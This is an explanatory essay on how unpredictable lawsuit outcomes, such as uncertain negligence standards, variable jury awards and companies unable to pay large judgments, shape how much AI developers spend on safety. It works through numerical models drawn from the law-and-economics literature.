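# How unpredictable litigation outcomes shape AI developers' safety investment

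## How tort law is meant to make companies spend on safety

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and collect money for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists its three purposes as compensation, punishment and deterrence. Deterrence works because a company that expects to pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to spend money on preventing it. But how much a company will pay is hard to predict. Juries disagree about fault and award very different amounts for similar injuries, and judges and appeal courts later cut or cancel many of the largest awards. If two legal systems charge companies the same amount on average, but payments are far less predictable in one, do companies invest differently in safety?

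Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a company accepts to make harm less likely or less severe. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must give the people who manage the gravest risks enough staff, money, information and computing resources, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department. Delay counts because a developer that holds a model back for two more months of testing loses two months of sales. These costs can be especially large for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

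### One claim, from injury to payment

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can combine two medicines, follows its answer and loses the use of her kidneys. The injury alone does not start a legal case. If she never connects it with the chatbot, or if a lawyer tells her that a suit would cost more than it could recover, the developer may pay nothing.

If she does sue, she becomes the plaintiff and the developer becomes the defendant. *Civil Cases*, a guide from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary, describes the steps. She first files a complaint, which describes her injury, explains how the developer caused it and asks the court for money or some other remedy. During discovery, the two sides must exchange documents and the names of witnesses, and lawyers question some of those witnesses under oath. An AI developer may have to hand over internal test results. If discovery leaves no important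 fact in dispute, the judge can decide the case without a trial, which is called summary judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas).

The two sides can also settle at any time, with the developer paying an agreed sum and the plaintiff dropping the claim. Most cases settle before trial, according to *How Does a Lawsuit Work?* by the law firm Stoel Rives. Each side bargains based on what a jury would probably do, so verdicts affect how much a company pays even if it settles every claim.

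If these two sides fail to agree, the jury first decides whether the developer is responsible, and the plaintiff has to show only that this is more likely than not. The jury then sets the amount. Compensatory damages make up for the victim's losses, including non-financial ones such as pain. Punitive damages are extra, and are meant to punish and deter serious misconduct. If the jury awards $12 million in compensatory damages and $30 million in punitive damages, newspapers report a verdict of $42 million.

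The developer now files post-trial motions, asking the judge to change the result or order a new trial. The judge may order remittitur, which requires the plaintiff to accept a smaller award or face a new trial. In Michigan, the judge must set the smaller award at the highest amount the evidence will support, and the plaintiff has 14 days to agree to it. Michigan Courts' *Remittitur and Additur*, a guide for judges, directs them to consider whether prejudice or sympathy produced the verdict and how it compares with awards in similar cases. Say the judge decides that the evidence supports at most $8 million in compensation, and the woman accepts. Additur does the opposite, raising an award that is too low. Many state courts allow it, but federal courts, which can use remittitur, have not been able to use additur since a 1935 Supreme Court decision, as Merriam-Webster's *Additur* records.

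A statutory cap, a maximum set by the legislature, may reduce the award again. If this state limits punitive damages to three times compensation, the $30 million in punitive damages falls to $24 million, for a total judgment of $32 million. The Constitution also limits punitive awards, but federal appeal courts disagree about how to reduce an excessive one. Some cut it outright, while the traditional rule lets the plaintiff choose a new trial instead, according to the legal scholar Murphy in *Judgment as a Matter of Law on Punitive Damages*.

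Then the developer appeals. A reversal is an appeal court's decision to set aside all or part of a judgment. The court can also let the plaintiff accept remittitur to avoid a reversal, according to FindLaw's *Remittitur*. Suppose the appeal judges find no basis for punitive damages and reverse that part of the judgment. The developer then owes $8 million, which it pays if it can. A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance can't cover the full judgment.

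### Negligence and strict liability

Whether the jury should have held the developer responsible at all depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law required, a level called the standard of care. The woman would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty (perhaps by releasing the chatbot without testing its medical answers), that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

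Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. American sellers are also strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. But in disputes over a product's design or warnings, the plaintiff wins if the company could have used a safer design or given a warning at reasonable cost. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, classes that test as negligence.

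Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. A developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers, as an article in Lawfare explains. By 9 December 2026, every EU member state must adopt a directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Claimants will still need to show a defect.

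### The accident model with predictable courts

Economists have a standard model of how much safety these rules should produce. In the version in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), an injurer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h.

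The company considers its own costs, including its expected liability, which is the average of the legal payments it foresees, weighted by their probability. For example, a 10 percent risk of paying $100,000 counts as $10,000. Economists call a company that reasons this way risk-neutral. The basic model also assumes that courts make no mistakes, victims always sue, and the company can always pay.

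Now let a developer spend x million dollars on safeguards, and let expected harm be 100e^(−x/10) million dollars. One accident costs $200 million, so the chance of an accident is 50 percent with no safeguards and falls from there. The total to minimise is

x + 100e^(−x/10)

and its slope is zero where 10e^(−x/10) = 1, which gives x = 10 ln 10, or about 23.0.

| Safeguards ($ million) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Harm avoided by one more dollar |
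|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100.0 | 100.0 | $10.00 |
| 10 | 18.4% | 36.8 | 46.8 | $3.68 |
| 20 | 6.8% | 13.5 | 33.5 | $1.35 |
| 23.0 | 5.0% | 10.0 | 33.0 | $1.00 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 5.0 | 35.0 | $0.50 |
| 40 | 0.9% | 1.8 | 41.8 | $0.18 |

At the best level of spending, there is still a 5 percent chance of a $200 million accident. More safeguards would reduce that chance, but each further dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A company that spends more than 23.0 is overcomplying in the economist's sense, and one that spends less is undercomplying.

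With no liability, the developer in this example spends nothing. (Customers who could judge the risk might pay extra for a safer product, but Shavell doubts that they can judge it for things as complicated as cars, drugs and machines.) Strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm, so its costs equal the total in the table, and it chooses to spend 23.0.

A negligence rule also leads the developer to the best level of care, but for a different reason. Suppose the court sets the standard of care at exactly $23.0 million. A developer that spends less pays for any accident, so its costs are again the total in the table, which is never below $33.0 million. A developer that spends $23.0 million owes nothing for accidents, so that is its only cost. Spending more would not reduce its liability any further, so it spends $23.0 million. Shavell credits a 1973 paper by Brown with the general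 proof that both rules lead to the best level of care.

But a court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the right level of care and find out what the company actually did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any conduct the court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how attentively staff read test results, rather than whether they ran the test. Under negligence, victims also bear the last $10 million of expected harm. The developer's prices need not cover that sum, so its product can spread more widely than if they did.

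### The safety signal

A company's safety signal is the amount by which its expected legal cost falls when it spends one more dollar on safety. Under error-free strict liability, expected legal cost equals expected harm, so the signal is the figure in the table's last column, which falls from $10 for the first dollar to $1 when spending reaches 23.0. The developer keeps spending as long as the signal is above $1.

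The signal to invest in safety is the amount of liability that another dollar of safety spending saves, and it can be weak even when the developer's total bill is large. Suppose that juries often blame the developer for injuries that had other causes, which costs it $40 million on average whatever safeguards it buys, and that most real victims never sue, so it pays for only a fifth of the harm it does cause. Its expected liability in millions of dollars is then 40 + 20e^(−x/10), and the signal falls to a dollar at x = 6.9. At that point the developer's average bill and the average harm are both $50 million, so comparing the two would make the courts appear accurate, even though the developer pays five times what it would under error-free strict liability and invests less than a third as much in safety.

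The incentive to spend on safety can also be weak when expected liability looks ordinary. Suppose a developer that can pay at most $50 million faces strict liability for the same $200 million accident. It stops spending at x = 9.2, where it has a 20 percent chance of losing its $50 million. Its expected liability is then $10 million, the same as that of a solvent developer that spends 23.0. Shavell illustrates the problem with a nuclear plant owner deciding whether to add a concrete shell that would matter only in a catastrophe whose losses exceeded the company's net worth.

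Negligence, by contrast, can give a developer a strong incentive to invest in safety even when it expects to pay no damages. A developer that spends $23.0 million on safeguards expects to pay nothing, but cutting that spending by $1 million would add about $11 million in expected liability. Total payouts, which people usually cite when they call liability heavy or light, are therefore a poor measure of the incentive.

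### Where the unpredictability comes in

Spread is how far possible outcomes lie from their average, and variance is one measure of it. Even with perfect courts there is some spread, since a developer that spends 23.0 on safety owes no damages 95 percent of the time and $200 million the rest. Unpredictable courts add more. Suppose one legal system charges $200 million after every accident, and another charges either $400 million or nothing, with equal probability. Expected liability is the same in both at every level of x, so a risk-neutral developer under strict liability spends 23.0 in either. Shavell reaches the same result for courts that cannot measure individual losses but estimate them correctly on average.

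In the simplest model, the answer to the opening question is no. This result assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes, that it can pay the $400 million, and that the coin flip doesn't depend on how careful the company was. Whether real unpredictability resembles such a coin flip depends on which part of the lawsuit produces it.

One part of the uncertainty is whether the developer will be found liable. Two juries can hear the same evidence about a testing programme and disagree about whether it was careful enough, and the developer pays full damages or nothing depending on the verdict. Under negligence, liability depends on what the developer did, so uncertainty about fault directly affects its choice of x.

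The size of the award depends more on the victim than on the company's conduct. A company is liable for the full injury even if a hidden condition made it worse, so the same mistake costs far more when the victim has such a condition. Juries also have no market price to consult when they value pain. Punitive damages are the exception, because they depend on what jurors think of the company's conduct, which may include its safety record.

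The last factor is the share of the award that remains after any reductions, which in the invented case was $8 million out of $42 million, or 19 percent. It depends on one judge's view of comparable awards, the state's statutes and which appeal judges hear the case. A developer choosing its safeguards years earlier can know little of this. The average share can also give a misleading estimate of what companies pay. Suppose juries award $10 million and $90 million equally often, and judges leave the smaller award alone and cut the larger to $30 million. The average payment is $20 million, but multiplying the average award by the average remaining share gives $33 million. This estimate is too high because the deepest cuts fall on the largest awards.

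## Models in which the company cannot tell what counts as careful enough

Under the negligence rule in the running example, the developer knew that $23.0 million of safeguards would satisfy a court, so it spent exactly that. A real developer has to guess how much is enough, because a jury doesn't decide what counted as reasonable care until after an accident. But the more it spends on safeguards, the more likely the jury is to find that it took reasonable care.

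In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) model how a company chooses its level of care when it knows the odds of each standard a court might apply, but not which one the court will apply. The company is risk-neutral and pays whatever the court orders. Their example is a railway deciding how much to spend on stopping sparks that could set fire to neighbouring fields. They also published the idea for lawyers in 1984 and in a journal version for economists in 1986, and Shavell reached the same main result independently.

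### What one more dollar of care buys

Let q(x) be the chance that the court will require more than the x million dollars the developer spent, and let H(x) be the expected harm, which in the running example is 100e^(−x/10) million dollars. If a negligent developer pays for all the harm, its expected total cost is

x + q(x)H(x)

Another dollar spent on care reduces the harm, but the developer counts only a fraction q of that reduction as a saving, where q is its chance of losing in court, because it pays nothing when it wins. This weakens its reason to be careful, just as a low chance of arrest weakens the deterrent effect of a prison sentence.

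Another dollar of care also makes the developer more likely to win. That is worth a lot, because a developer that wins escapes the whole bill, including the harm that even a very careful company would have caused. Adding the two savings gives the safety signal:

−q(x)H′(x) − q′(x)H(x)

Here −H′ is the harm that one more dollar avoids, and −q′ is the fall in the chance of losing for each extra million dollars of care. At the best level of care, one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of harm, so −H′ is 1. The developer overcomplies if the signal is still above $1 at that point, which happens when

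−q′(x)H(x) > 1 − q(x)

The left side is the value of better odds in court. The right side is the chance of escaping liability, which is also the share of each dollar of avoided harm that the developer would not have had to pay. If the right side is larger, the developer undercomplies.

Court errors can distort a developer's incentives even when courts are as likely to ask for too much care as too little. A 1977 textbook by the legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that only biased errors affect incentives, and Calfee and Craswell wrote partly to correct this. With unbiased errors, a developer taking the best level of care loses half the time, so it saves only 50 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. For its incentive to be right, the better odds in court that come with more care would have to save it exactly another 50 cents, and there is no reason why they should. The errors don't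 cancel out because the developer pays for all the harm when a court asks too much but receives nothing when a court asks too little. Calfee and Craswell show that paying companies that exceed the standard would remove the distortion, although every company would then have to go to court to pay or collect.

### The running example with an uncertain standard

Suppose the possible standards follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on $23.0 million. The standard deviation measures their spread, and about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre.

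When the developer spends $23.0 million on care, $10 million of expected harm remains. If the standard deviation is $4 million, spending another million cuts the chance of losing by about 10 percentage points, which is worth about $1 million to the developer, and the reduction in harm is worth another $500,000. Each extra dollar of care therefore returns about $1.50, so the developer keeps spending until it reaches $24.9 million. If the standard deviation is $16 million, the same extra million cuts the chance of losing by only 2.5 points. Each extra dollar then returns only 75 cents, so the developer stops at $20.8 million.

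The switch happens when one more million dollars buys exactly 5 percentage points. The height of the bell curve at its centre is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, so the switch happens at a standard deviation of 7.98.

| Standard deviation ($ million) | Safety signal at 23.0 | Care chosen ($ million) | Chance of accident | Chance of losing in court after an accident | Expected liability ($ million) |
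|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.49 | 24.6 | 4.3% | 6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | $2.49 | 25.2 | 4.0% | 14% | 1.1 |
| 4 | $1.50 | 24.9 | 4.1% | 32% | 2.6 |
| 8 | $1.00 | 23.0 | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 16 | $0.75 | 20.8 | 6.2% | 55% | 6.9 |

The company takes the most care when the legal standard is slightly uncertain. Its spending peaks at about 25.3, when the standard deviation is near 2.5, because a small margin of safety then makes it almost certain to win in court. As uncertainty grows, the same margin gives less protection. When the standard deviation increases from 4 to 16, expected liability rises from $2.6 million to $6.9 million, while spending on safeguards falls by $4.1 million.

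The distortions in this example also add little to the total cost. The cost of care plus expected harm is $33.0 million at its minimum and stays below $33.3 million in every row, because the total changes slowly near the minimum.

Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reran a simulation from the 1986 version of the model, and it shows the same pattern. The scale measures riskiness, like a driver's speed, so higher numbers mean less care, and the best level is 500. The company chooses 407 at a standard deviation of 100, which is too careful. It chooses exactly 500 at a standard deviation of 400, and 626 at 1,000, which is not careful enough. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry on this literature, concludes that too much care is the usual result unless decision-makers disagree greatly, which in the running example means a standard deviation of more than about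 a third of the standard itself.

The value of better odds depends not only on the spread but also on how much harm remains when a company is as careful as it should be. If safeguards were so effective that only $2 million of expected harm remained at the best level of care, then with a standard deviation of 4, better odds would be worth 20 cents on the dollar instead of $1. The signal would be 70 cents, and the developer would undercomply. Calfee and Craswell likewise conclude, in general terms, that undercompliance is most likely where the best level of care removes nearly all of the risk.

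Courts could correct for this by aiming at a different standard. With a standard deviation of 4, the developer would choose 23.0 if courts aimed at about 20.1. Each standard deviation would require a different correction. Calfee and Craswell also caution that very little is known about how changing the wording of a standard, such as through a new jury instruction, affects what juries do.

### Paying for all the harm or only for the extra harm

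The models so far assume that a developer that falls short of the standard pays for all the harm, including harm that would have happened even if it had met the standard. Economists call this full damages. The legal scholars Grady and Kahan objected that negligence law makes a company pay only for the harm its negligence caused. The models' result changes completely under this rule, which is called incremental damages.

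Schwartz retells Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly believes that it is eleven. Someone who builds a ten-foot fence is therefore always negligent, but pays only for injuries from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high, since higher balls would have cleared the required fence too. Because ten feet is the best height, raising the fence by a foot costs more than those injuries, so the builder keeps the ten-foot fence and pays, and the courts' excessive standard has no effect on care.

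A company still discounts the harm it causes if there is any chance that a court will excuse it for taking less than the best level of care, and nothing offsets this. A developer that spends x and falls short of a standard s pays H(x) − H(s), which shrinks to nothing as x approaches s. There is therefore no reward for narrowly meeting the standard, and the term −q′(x)H(x) drops out. The signal at 23.0 is then 50 cents whatever the spread, and the developer always takes too little care. It spends 20.2 when the standard deviation is 4 and 18.2 when it is 16.

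| Standard deviation ($ million) | Full damages | Incremental damages | Full damages, doubled | Incremental damages, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 27.1 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |

*Care chosen, in $ million. The best level is 23.0.*

So whether a moderately uncertain standard makes companies too careful or not careful enough depends on a rule about causation. Schwartz finds Grady and Kahan persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts apply the rule only when they can tell which injuries proper care would have prevented. They can tell with a cricket ball, but when a speeding car hits a pedestrian, nobody knows whether it would have hit the same person at the lawful speed, and courts often ignore the question.

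The developer's accident is more like the car example. A developer that spends 20.8 has a 6.2 percent chance of an accident, and spending 23.0 would have reduced it to 5.0 percent. About four in five of its accidents would therefore have happened anyway, but no evidence will show whether a particular one was among them. Full damages are $200 million, while incremental damages calculated from these probabilities would be about $40 million. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, writes that courts usually don't make this statistical reduction. Grady and Kahan's version fits better where the evidence does show what the missing precaution would have done, for instance that a skipped test would have caught one fault but not another.

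### Why multiplying damages can overshoot

When some wrongdoers escape punishment, a traditional remedy is to make the others pay more. If a violation has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty should be four times the harm. The idea goes back to Bentham, and some American judges have cited it as a reason for punitive damages.

At the best level of care, the developer loses half its cases, so this rule would double the damages. Doubling works for incremental damages because it raises the signal at 23.0 from 50 cents to exactly $1. It fails with full damages because it also doubles the value of better odds in court. When the standard deviation is 16, doubling takes the developer from spending $2.2 million too little to spending $3.0 million too much, and the right multiplier is 1.33. When the standard deviation is 4, the right multiplier is 0.67, so the court would have to cut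 damages by a third to get the best level of care.

Craswell illustrates the problem with a company that has a 1 percent chance of leaking toxic waste. A leak does $6 million of harm, or $5 million if the company takes a precaution. The precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that. Suppose it also reduces the chance of punishment after a leak from 25 percent to 10 percent. Without any damages multiplier, the precaution cuts the company's expected liability from $15,000 to $5,000. This $10,000 saving equals the expected harm prevented, so the company already has the right incentive even though it would usually escape punishment for a leak.

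If courts multiply all damages by four, the saving becomes $40,000, and the company would spend up to four times what the precaution is worth. This happens even though a multiplier of four looks right for the careless company and too low for the careful one. How far the multiplier should be below the traditional one depends on how quickly the chance of punishment falls as care increases. The right multiplier would be 2 if the precaution reduced that chance only to 20 percent, and 0.8 if it reduced it to 5 percent.

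A court could fix the traditional rule by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant. The careless company would then pay four times $6 million, or $24 million, and the careful one ten times $5 million, or $50 million. This would give companies the right incentives, because the larger multiplier offsets the careful company's lower chance of being held liable. But few judges would want to explain to a company why it owed twice as much for having been more careful, and Craswell knows of few if any legal systems that work this way.

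Risk aversion acts much like a multiplier. A company that fears large losses will pay more than the expected saving to reduce its chance of losing in court, and Calfee and Craswell show that under full damages this pushes it towards more care. If a developer in the running example would pay a third more than its expected liability to remove the risk, it would spend about 23.0 on care when the standard deviation is 16, because its risk aversion would just offset the weak signal. When the standard deviation is 4, the signal is already too strong, so any risk aversion raises spending further above the best level.

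### When uncertainty costs the company money

Vague law can raise a company's costs without making it spend more on safeguards, so companies' frequent complaints about vagueness don't show that it makes them spend too much on compliance. In the running example, the developer spends the same on safeguards whether the standard is certain or has a standard deviation of 8, but its total cost (safeguards plus expected liability) rises from $23.0 million to $28.0 million. With a standard deviation of 16, the total falls slightly, to $27.7 million.

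In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov ask when more uncertainty must hurt a risk-neutral company. Their example is a livestock farm that chooses how much of its waste to capture without knowing how much the regulator will require. They find that more uncertainty could hurt or help the farm in a setting like Calfee and Craswell's, where any shortfall brings the same penalty.

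Greater uncertainty about the requirement always hurts the farm if the chance of enforcement grows with the size of the shortfall. Suppose the farm captures 60 percent of its waste, and the regulator is equally likely to require 50 or 70 percent. In the model, each point of shortfall adds one percentage point to the chance of enforcement, so the farm faces no chance in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second, for an average of 5 percent. If the regulator is instead equally likely to require 30 or 90 percent, the average requirement is the same, but the average chance of enforcement rises to 15 percent. It rises because a larger shortfall makes enforcement more likely, while exceeding the requirement by a wider margin brings no added benefit.

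The same holds if the penalty, rather than the chance of enforcement, grows with the shortfall. Tort law partly works this way, because juries award punitive damages for especially bad conduct. So a risk-neutral company could sensibly want clearer negligence law. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. In this model, even risk-neutral businesses could prefer that trade, though economists might read it as risk aversion.

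Uncertainty can also help the company. If a cautious regulator must approve a project in advance, and does so only when the project clearly exceeds the requirement, vaguer law makes it more likely that the regulator will turn out to require very little. None of these results concerns safety directly. The farm may end up poorer whether it responds to more uncertainty by capturing more waste or less.

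Raskolnikov doubts that the best level of care is a useful yardstick, because for many laws nobody knows what it is. He looks instead at the chance that a court will find the company's conduct lawful. In his simulations and in most of those from the 1986 paper, that chance rises steadily as the law becomes clearer. It also rises in the running example, from 45 to 94 percent as the standard deviation falls from 16 to 1. But it is the wrong measure for safety. Reducing the standard deviation from 4 to 2 raises the developer's chance of winning from 68 to 86 percent but barely changes its spending on safeguards.

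### Arguments that uncertain standards can help

In the models so far, all companies face the same costs and benefits. Several later papers drop this assumption and find that uncertainty can be useful because it can separate companies that a single clear standard would treat alike.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, considers an authority that fines companies above some threshold for certain conduct but cannot see how much each company gains from it. His example is an EU rule that exempts certain exclusive-dealing contracts if the companies' market shares are below 30 percent. If everyone could measure market share exactly, every company below 30 percent would use these contracts, even for a trivial gain, and a large enough fine would deter every company above 30 percent, no matter how much the company would gain.

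A company with a 25 percent share has to worry that the authority will measure it at 31 percent. If the fine is €10 million and the chance of that error is 20 percent, the company goes ahead only if the contract is worth more than €2 million to it. A company with a 35 percent share may go ahead if its gain is large enough to justify the risk. Lang proves that both changes are improvements if the authority has set the threshold optimally.

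Uncertainty about which judge will hear a case can have a similar effect. In *Filtering Tort Accidents*, De Mot, Depoorter and Miceli (2020) imagine three injurers who can each prevent a harm of 100, at costs of 30, 60 and 90. All three should do so. Three-quarters of judges apply the law correctly, but the rest excuse anyone whose precautions would have cost more than 50.

If injurers know which judge they will face, the two with higher costs take no care whenever the judge is lenient, and society loses an average of 4.17 per injurer. If they don't know, each expects to pay 75 for being careless, so the injurer with a cost of 60 always takes care and only the one with a cost of 90 never does. The average loss falls to 3.33 because the accidents that uncertainty prevents are the ones that were cheapest to prevent.

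The result depends on how lenient the lenient judges are. If they excused only injurers with costs above 80, knowing the judge would lead to a lower average loss (0.83) than not knowing (3.33). The comparison also assumes that some judges make mistakes. If all judges were correct, there would be no loss, so the result supports assigning judges at random but not tolerating their mistakes.

*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) presents the model closest to ordinary negligence. Courts hold everyone to the care of a reasonable person and make little allowance for what care costs a particular defendant. If the standard is certain, companies with different costs all take exactly the required care. If it is uncertain, liability no longer drops suddenly at the standard, so companies with lower costs of care take more care than the others.

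In the running example, suppose one developer pays 80 cents for safeguards that cost an average developer a dollar, and another pays $1.25. Measured at average prices, the first should buy $25.3 million of safeguards and the second $20.8 million. If the standard is certain, at $23.0 million, both buy that amount. If it is uncertain, with a standard deviation of $8 million, they buy $24.4 million and $21.4 million, which is much closer to the ideal for each. With a standard deviation of $4 million, the sorting is worse because both have an incentive to take extra care. The developer with higher costs buys $24.0 million, which is further from its ideal than under the certain standard.

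Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add a second mechanism, which they call projection. A company that doesn't know what counts as reasonable may judge from its own situation. If it finds testing cheap, it will tend to think testing is cheap for others too, and expect courts to require a lot of it. Companies that find testing expensive will expect a laxer standard. Beliefs about the standard then vary across companies roughly as an ideal law tailored to each company would.

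In these arguments, legal uncertainty can help, but only by making up for another defect: a fixed fine, biased judges or one standard for everybody. If companies paid for the harm they caused, as under error-free strict liability, each would weigh its own costs against that harm, and the sorting would happen without any vagueness. Uncertainty about the standard of care would also stop mattering, because a developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been.

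### What the models assume and cannot show

All of these calculations assume that the company knows the odds, a situation economists call risk. Under ambiguity, the company does not know the odds, which may be closer to the position of AI developers while their standard of care remains unsettled. Raskolnikov notes that the literature on uncertain legal standards deals with risk. Among the work Lang reviews, the nearest exception is a 2013 paper by Lang and Wambach on insurance fraud, in which keeping the chance of an audit unclear can deter fraud by people who dislike ambiguity. But the uncertainty in that paper is about detection, and it is the same for everyone however they behave.

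In the model, an ambiguity-averse developer might take more care when it is unsure where courts will centre the standard of care. Suppose the centre could be either 23.0 or 27.0, and the developer plans for the worse case. With a standard deviation of 4 and full damages, its spending rises from 24.9 to 27.0. Pessimism about the spread has no such clear effect, because a wider spread can either raise or lower the chance of losing.

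A company's estimate of the odds would come mostly from its lawyers. In American tax practice, lawyers grade their opinions from "will" (very likely to succeed) down to "reasonable basis", and often attach percentages. Raskolnikov argues that such advice drifts as lawyers converge on one reading of a vague rule and clients press them to approve cheaper and cheaper positions. As a result, companies grow more confident in a laxer standard although the law has not changed. If the same happens in negligence law, companies could take too little care even where the model, given the true odds, predicts too much.

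The bell curve is also a convenient assumption. With a standard deviation of 16, it puts about 7.5 percent of the possible standards below zero, so a developer that spent nothing on safety would still sometimes win. Raskolnikov makes this objection to the most uncertain cases in the 1986 simulations. The objection matters because those are the cases in which companies take too little care under full damages.

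The models also assume that care is a single quantity that developers can adjust by degrees and courts can observe. If a developer's only choice is whether to run a particular test, the result can change. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing in court if it runs the test and an 80 percent chance if it doesn't. Running the test then reduces expected liability by only 70 percent of the damages. The test becomes less worthwhile both when courts hold careful developers liable and when they excuse careless ones. Schwartz describes a separate group of models built this way, in which legal error always reduces compliance. Where courts can observe only some precautions, developers are pushed towards extra care only in those.

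The largest gap is in the evidence. The direction of the effect in the running example depends on whether another million dollars of safeguards would cut the chance of losing by more or less than 5 percentage points. Determining this for a real company would require data on how often courts err, in which direction, and how companies respond. Schwartz found no such evidence in 1998 and thought its absence greatly reduced the theory's practical use.

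## Models in which the size of the final payment is uncertain

Even under strict liability, a developer has to guess how large the payment after an accident will be. In the running example, an accident does $200 million of harm. Suppose that half of juries award $50 million for it, 40 percent award $150 million, and 10 percent award $1,150 million. The average is

0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,150 = 200

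so juries are right on average, though no jury ever awards the right amount.

### When only the average matters

As with the court that charges $400 million or nothing, a risk-neutral developer that can pay any award takes the same care here as it would if every jury awarded exactly $200 million, because its safeguards do nothing to the mix of juries. If the average payment after an accident is A million dollars, expected liability is 0.5Ae^(−x/10), and the developer's cheapest choice is

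x = 10 ln(A/20)

For A = 200 this gives 23.0 again. Each halving of the average payment takes about $6.9 million off spending on safeguards.

The same reasoning applies to how much effort courts should put into measuring harm. Kaplow and Shavell found in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) that accurate damages improve safety only to the extent that companies know what harm they might cause when they choose their precautions. A developer might sell one product to hospitals, where an accident does $350 million of harm, and another to hobbyists, where it does $50 million. The best spending on safeguards is $28.6 million for the hospital product and $9.2 million for the other. If courts awarded $200 million in either case, the developer would spend $23.0 million on each, which is too little for the hospitals and far too much for the hobbyists.

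But a developer that thinks both kinds of user equally likely, and can't tell which it will get, spends $23.0 million whether courts award the average or the exact harm, so exact awards don't increase safety spending. Much of what makes one victim's loss larger than another's, such as a hidden medical condition, is something a developer can't know in advance.

Accurate damages give a company a reason to learn in advance how much harm it might cause. If awards match the harm, a developer that learns beforehand who its users will be can lower its expected total cost by about $4.1 million, so it would pay up to that much for the research. If every award is $200 million, the research is worth nothing to the developer. This may matter a good deal for AI developers, because part of their safety investment goes into testing what harm their models could do.

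Kaplow and Shavell expect both sides to spend heavily on evidence of damages, even where accuracy has no effect on anyone's precautions, because every dollar that a plaintiff proves comes from the defendant. For losses that are hard to measure, Shavell prefers that courts use a simple formula and refuse to hear arguments about it. A formula that is right on average would preserve the incentive to take precautions and save legal fees.

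### Awards larger than the company can pay

If the developer has $400 million in assets and no insurance, it can pay the two smaller awards in full, but a plaintiff who wins $1,150 million collects only $400 million. The average payment falls to $125 million, and the developer spends $18.3 million on safeguards. The chance of an accident rises from 5 to 8 percent.

The spread of awards causes this fall, since the developer could easily pay the average award. If every jury awarded $200 million, the developer would pay all of it and spend the full $23.0 million on safeguards. So if a company can afford a typical award but not an extreme one, less predictable awards weaken its incentive to invest in safety, even when juries are right on average. This is the theory's clearest case of unpredictability itself reducing safety investment.

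One remedy is therefore to make awards more alike. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, study companies that might not be able to pay. They find that if care reduces only the chance of an accident, the best rule is negligence, with courts awarding the average harm instead of the harm in each case. They also cite a 1994 paper by Boyd and Ingberman in which punitive damages solve the problem. In the running example, courts would have to multiply every award by about 1.9. The developer would then pay about $94 million, $282 million or $400 million. The average payment would again be $200 million, because the multiplier raises the awards that the developer can pay in full.

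Limited assets have a different effect on precautions that make accidents smaller. Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening whatever the developer does. It would cause $500 million of harm, but a $20 million containment system would reduce that to $100 million. The system is worth buying because it prevents $40 million of expected harm.

A developer with $400 million in assets buys the system, because the system and the remaining expected liability together cost $30 million, while going without would cost an expected $40 million. A developer with $250 million goes without, even though it could have paid the $100 million in full, because its expected liability without the system is only $25 million. In Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's model of such precautions, a company takes either the best level of care or none, since a partial reduction in harm is worthless to a company that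 will lose everything anyway.

When a company can take precautions both to prevent accidents and to reduce the harm they do, it may replace one kind with the other. The paper's example is a ship, where better navigation equipment prevents wrecks and lifeboats reduce the number of deaths. In the running example, suppose an accident does $400 million of harm, or $200 million if the developer has paid $5 million for a shutdown system. The cheapest plan for society is to buy the system and spend $23.0 million on preventing accidents.

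A developer with $300 million skips the system and spends $27.1 million on prevention. Its own expected cost is $37.1 million, compared with $38.0 million under the better plan. The probability of an accident falls from 5 percent to 3.3 percent, but an accident does twice as much harm, so expected harm rises from $10 million to $13.3 million. The testing budget alone would therefore overstate how careful this developer is.

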